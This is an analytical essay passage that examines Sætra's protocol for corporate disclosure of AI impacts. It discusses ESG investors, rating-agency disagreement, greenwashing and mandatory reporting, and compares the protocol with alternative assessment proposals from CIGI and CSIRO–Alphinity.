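A company can hide a problem most easily in the first step. If the firm in the example leaves its recruitment software out of the descriptive statement, it will not have to assess the software's impact, list the risks or plan any action, and its report will still look complete. Thomas and colleagues think certification by trusted third parties will be necessary to strengthen companies' commitments. To catch this omission, a certifier would have to compare the descriptive statement with the firm's software contracts, because the published figures would not reveal it.

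## Whether disclosure makes companies answer for their AI

Even a complete and certified report changes nothing until someone outside the company reads it and acts on it. Sætra's account of how this happens is spread over the 2021 article and his first interview with Pondering AI. As an argument, it runs roughly like this:

1. Companies pursue profit, so society should not rely on them to behave ethically of their own accord.
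2. If companies disclose what their AI does, investors, customers and regulators can tell good conduct from bad.
3. These groups will reward the good and punish the bad, heavily enough to affect profits.
4. Companies that disclose their AI's impacts will therefore behave better, in order to protect their profits.

The first premise is reasonable, but the second and third are much less certain, especially when the people an AI system harms are neither shareholders nor customers of the company.

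### Profit and good intentions

In an interview with Pondering AI, Sætra said society "definitely shouldn't" expect corporations to act as agents of social good. He mentioned Adam Smith's baker, who supplies bread to make money and not out of kindness, and the economist Milton Friedman's doctrine that a company's business is to make profits for its owners. The clothing company Patagonia is the usual example of a firm that exists to do good, but Sætra thinks such firms are very rare. He wants "foolproof" rules that still work when managers care only about money.

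This is a sensible way to design rules, but the protocol is voluntary. A company that cares only about profit will not publish a list of its AI's harms unless it expects to gain by it.

In 2021 Sætra also suggested that companies could improve without pressure from outsiders, because some do not know what their AI does and finding out could be enough to make them change. This is plausible when the harm also hurts the company, as when recruitment software rejects good candidates, but much less so when the harm is profitable. If a video platform learned that its recommendations kept teenagers awake at night, Sætra's own premise implies that it would not change the recommendations until somebody made them expensive to keep.

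### Whether readers can judge what they read

Minkkinen, Niukkanen and Mäntymäki (2022), in *What about investors?*, asked whether investors consider AI when they analyse a company's ESG performance. They interviewed five senior Finnish experts: two chief executives of AI firms and three specialists in responsible investment, at a bank, a pension insurer and an asset manager. All five said that the responsible use of AI was not yet an everyday topic for investors. The specialist at the bank knew of no standard investors could use to check whether AI was used responsibly, and said people paid attention once something had gone wrong in public.

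Minkkinen and colleagues list this habit of waiting for a scandal as one of four bottlenecks. The other three are that investors and companies lack usable measures for a company as a whole, tools for tracing AI's effects through supply chains, and guidance on trade-offs, such as between privacy and transparency. The protocol is most obviously useful against the first bottleneck, because companies that use it are meant to look for harms before they become news.

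The protocol may also help with supply chains. *AI-Related Risk* (2023), a paper by Mardi Witzel and Niraj Bhargava for the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes it as using three scopes of impact and considering where in the supply chain people experience those impacts. Companies already report greenhouse gases in three scopes: their own emissions, those from the energy they buy, and those from the rest of their value chain. Sætra presumably had this scheme in mind. The pension specialist whom Minkkinen and colleagues interviewed drew a similar comparison and added that AI at a supplier is harder to assess.

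Five interviews held in one country before ChatGPT's release are weak evidence of how much investors know today. Investors are now far more familiar with AI, but they can know a lot about how much money a system might make without knowing whom it treats unfairly.

Investors often leave this work to agencies that rate companies on ESG, but the agencies disagree a great deal. MIT Sloan reports that in an early version of one study, the ratings of five prominent agencies had an average correlation of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. At that level, one agency's ratings account for only about 37% of the variation in another's.

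In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019) explained why ESG rating agencies disagree. Agencies may consider different subjects (scope), judge the same subject by different evidence (measurement), or give the same subject more or less importance (weight). In measuring discrimination, for example, one agency might check whether a company has a policy and another might count complaints. For the version published in 2022, the researchers sorted 709 indicators from six agencies into common categories. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

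Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a firm influenced the scores it gave that firm in particular categories. An agency could therefore rate a company's AI generously because it already thought well of the company, and a company that fixed a biased system might not get a better rating.

This weakens the second premise but doesn't refute it. If measurement is the main problem, comparable figures such as the shortlisting rates of men and women would probably help, which supports Sætra's idea of asking every company the same questions about an activity. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) think ESG ratings contain some signal despite the noise, especially about stock returns. They oppose standardising the ratings, because that would fix an imperfect measure in place and companies would learn to manipulate it. Standardising disclosures is different from standardising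 ratings, but a fixed list of questions about AI could invite the same manipulation.

### What investors, customers and regulators punish

If readers understand a report, Sætra expects a company that neglects its AI's harms to find it harder to raise money and attract good workers, and to damage its relations with suppliers and customers. He calls this losing its "social license to operate", the informal acceptance a business needs from the people around it.

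Most ESG investors, however, are seeking financial returns rather than trying to make companies ethical. Minkkinen and colleagues define ESG investing as using ESG information to reduce risk and secure returns, which distinguishes it from investing on moral grounds. They cite an analysis of more than 2,000 studies, most of which found that companies with better ESG performance also did better financially. That is encouraging for Sætra, but part of the reason could be that profitable companies can afford better policies. The research also concerns ESG in general, not AI.

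CIGI offers an example that does involve AI. In February 2023 Google's shares fell 9% in one day, a loss of about $100 billion, after people learned that its new chatbot, Bard, had made a factual error. Witzel and Bhargava take this as evidence that AI risks are material to investors, and it does show that markets can react quickly. But investors were presumably worried that Google had a weak product, not that Bard had hurt anyone. They also learned of the error without a sustainability report.

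A better argument for why investors might care about harm to outsiders is that a pension fund with shares in hundreds of companies loses money if one of them imposes costs on the others. If a lender's software steers people into loans they cannot repay, the lender may profit for a while, but shops and landlords in the same portfolio will suffer. CIGI mentions this argument but starts with risks to the individual firm and leaves information about such harm for later. The argument would not cover everyone, since rejecting a few hundred qualified job applicants is unlikely to noticeably affect any fund's returns.

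Customers also have limited power. They can leave a company whose AI treats them badly if they notice and have an alternative, but a rejected job applicant has no business to take elsewhere.

Regulators are in a stronger position because they can act for people with no market power. Sætra sees them as essential, and told Pondering AI that regulation should prevent the worst conduct while markets reward the best. He also worried that the technology industry has most of the expertise, spends heavily on lobbying and prefers an "ethical checklist" to binding rules. This is awkward for the protocol, since a company could present its completed report as such a checklist and argue that no law is necessary.

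### Greenwashing

Sætra knows that companies might use his methods for greenwashing. In the interview, he complained about firms that put the colourful SDG boxes on their websites and announce that they are doing good. In the 2021 article, he concedes that companies could still use the goals as "window dressing" under his framework.

Sætra replies that the framework requires a company to report benefits and harms together, so it can't publish only success stories. He adds that regulators and others increasingly demand honest information.

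Requiring companies to list harms helps expose one kind of greenwashing, because anyone can see when the negative side of a table is blank. But a company can fill the space with a minor harm, such as the electricity its office chatbot uses, and leave out the software that decides which workers to dismiss.

Dishonest reporting can be hard to detect even when honesty is required. The asset manager interviewed by Minkkinen and colleagues said that when a company publishes AI principles, everyone believes it follows them until there is proof it doesn't. Another of the five interviewees feared that checking for published principles could become a box-ticking exercise, with nobody interested in whether the company applied them. The specialist at the bank was more hopeful and thought investors would learn from seeing bad examples. That may be right, but people could suffer a lot of harm in the meantime.

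One of the chief executives warned that the market might decide overly cautious companies were "too ethical". A firm that discloses its AI's faults could look worse than a competitor that keeps quiet, at least until investors know enough to be suspicious of the competitor.

### Companies that may be too big to care

Sætra also considers the objection that the largest technology companies are too powerful for better reporting to influence them. He replies that even these companies cannot resist the collective pressure of markets, customers and regulators, and that the framework can help even if they don't use it. He argues that once some companies use it, everyone will understand AI's effects better, including those of companies that refuse.

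If a few dozen employers published shortlisting rates for the same recruitment product, and the rates were consistently lower for women, readers would learn something important about the supplier, even if it published nothing itself. A regulator could then investigate the supplier.

The method depends on some employers publishing their results first. They would bear the embarrassment, and most of the benefit would go to other people. The method also reveals much less about systems that only one company operates, such as a search engine's ranking or a social network's feed, because those systems have no customers who could test them and publish comparable results.

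Market pressure is also weakest on the companies Sætra has in mind. A company with enormous profits can fund its own growth without pleasing lenders, and its users may have no good alternative. Regulators remain the most credible threat. In 2021 Sætra pointed to Europe's growing willingness to regulate data and AI, and the EU's AI Act became law in 2024.

### Making companies disclose

If honest companies lose out by disclosing first, the obvious answer is to require all companies to disclose. Some evidence suggests that requirements at least get companies to publish. According to research cited by Minkkinen and colleagues, US companies have been more open about governance, which the Securities and Exchange Commission requires them to report on, than about social and environmental matters.

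In December 2023, Sætra told Pondering AI that companies should have to report the environmental effects of training and running AI systems, though he did not call for compulsory disclosure of other impacts. He thought a requirement would push people to develop the missing standard measure. They could start from life-cycle assessment, an established method that adds up a product's effects from manufacture to disposal. He also doubted that the figures were as hard to obtain as companies implied, because ChatGPT ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and Microsoft advertised its ability to give Azure customers this sort of information. As far as he could tell, the companies could already have disclosed the numbers, but perhaps had an interest in not doing so.

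Requiring companies to publish figures could be useful even before there is an agreed way to calculate them. Companies have little reason to agree on a method while they are allowed to publish nothing. At first they would probably choose whichever method made them look best, but even inconsistent figures would give researchers something to check.

In the same interview, Sætra complained that he had seen many initiatives on auditing and regulating AI but no great ones on automation, inequality and the concentration of power and wealth. He wanted more democratic engagement with these questions as well as better laws.

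Company reports probably can't do much about the macro-level effects of AI. If a thousand firms each use AI to replace fifty workers, each can truthfully report a small effect, even though 50,000 people have lost their jobs. No firm's action plan can deal with that total, because only governments can make the necessary decisions about taxes, welfare and competition. A macro-level question in a company's report might at least prompt managers to mention the problem.

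The EU has expanded and then narrowed mandatory disclosure since Sætra wrote in 2021 that demands for honest information were "growing stronger by the day". In 2022 it adopted a broad sustainability reporting directive based on double materiality. In early 2026 it limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and an annual turnover above €450 million, which excludes an AI developer with 400 staff, however many people its systems affect.

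A general duty to report also does not guarantee that companies will say anything useful about AI. CIGI wrote in 2023 that none of the widely used ESG frameworks had standards specifically for AI. Alphinity and CSIRO's *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024) also concluded that existing ESG frameworks lacked measures for the responsible use of AI, although some covered related subjects such as data privacy.

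### Who should assess the company

Under Sætra's protocol, a company assesses itself and outsiders judge the result. Others have proposed giving investors or standard-setters a larger part.

Witzel and Bhargava would still have companies assess themselves, but they make eight recommendations to the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes standards for investors, and want it to decide what companies must cover. A company would begin by stating its role, such as developing AI, buying it or hosting it for others, and this would determine how much more it had to disclose. A light user of low-risk AI would have to report relatively little. This statement resembles the first step of Sætra's protocol, but he favours double materiality, whereas Witzel and Bhargava deliberately consider only financial risks to the firm.

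Witzel and Bhargava, writing for CIGI, also supply some of the detailed evidence missing from Sætra's criticism of SASB. They examined SASB's standard for software and IT services, the industry that probably overlaps most with AI. Its privacy and security metrics include the number of data breaches and the number of users whose information a company uses for secondary purposes, but the standard has no metrics for whether an AI model is accurate, fair or explainable. This is only one of 77 industries, but it is the one where such metrics would be most likely to appear. Bhargava runs NuEnergy.ai, where Witzel is an associate. The firm offers AI governance training and measurement software, and would probably gain from new reporting rules.

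Minkkinen and colleagues want investors to do more of the assessing. They see ESG analysis as a possible form of AI auditing and wonder whether specialised AI rating agencies might emerge. They object that Sætra's 2021 framework considers AI's impacts but not how a company governs the processes behind them. The protocol's action plan partly addresses this objection. Minkkinen and colleagues also warn against relying on investors alone, because investors took up climate change rather late and it is still far from solved.

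The philosopher James Brusseau raises a more basic objection. He argues that ESG does not work for AI because ESG assesses groups, while AI uses data about particular people and affects their ability to decide things for themselves. He has a point, since recruitment software could shortlist men and women at identical rates and still reject a particular woman for an absurd reason. Brusseau would score companies from 0 to 2 on each of a set of ethical principles. But that woman would learn even less from a fairness score of 1 than from the shortlisting rates, and only the rates would reveal a pattern of discrimination.

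The most developed of these proposals is the April 2024 investor toolkit from CSIRO and Alphinity, an Australian investment manager. It connects Australia's eight AI ethics principles to 12 ESG topics, from greenhouse gas emissions to board and management, and provides spreadsheets that investors use to assess a company directly. The investor takes up to three steps, as needed, to assess the likely effects of the company's AI, check indicators of how well the company governs it, and examine particular risks more closely.

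Alphinity and CSIRO based their framework on interviews with 28 listed companies, about 60% of them Australian and a quarter in finance, and on desk research into 25 more. The companies interviewed had agreed to discuss their AI with an investor, so they may well have been more comfortable with their record than most. They were also large, although Alphinity and CSIRO think the ideas can apply to companies of any size.

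Alphinity and CSIRO explicitly leave out the SDGs, and none of their 12 topics is inequality or market power, the subjects Sætra thought people neglected. Topics such as human rights and labour management would cover some of the same issues. Investors may have less reason to ask whether a company has too much power, since a company with little competition can be a very good investment.

Direct questioning has a clear advantage over reading reports. Alphinity and CSIRO note that companies do not often publish measures of responsible AI. An investor with a large stake can ask for them, and ask again if the answer is vague. But the answers may remain private, and a rejected job applicant cannot question the company in the same way. Sætra's protocol would put less pressure on a company to answer, but anyone could read what the company published.

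### Whether anyone has used the protocol

An online search for the protocol by name finds bibliographic records, interviews with Sætra and papers that cite his article, but no company that has used it. A company could have used the four steps internally or borrowed the ideas under another name, and a more thorough search of sustainability reports might find an example.

Sætra predicts that disclosure will lead to reward or punishment, and that this will change how companies behave. But no known published report follows the protocol, so nobody can check whether investors react to one or whether companies carry out their action plans.
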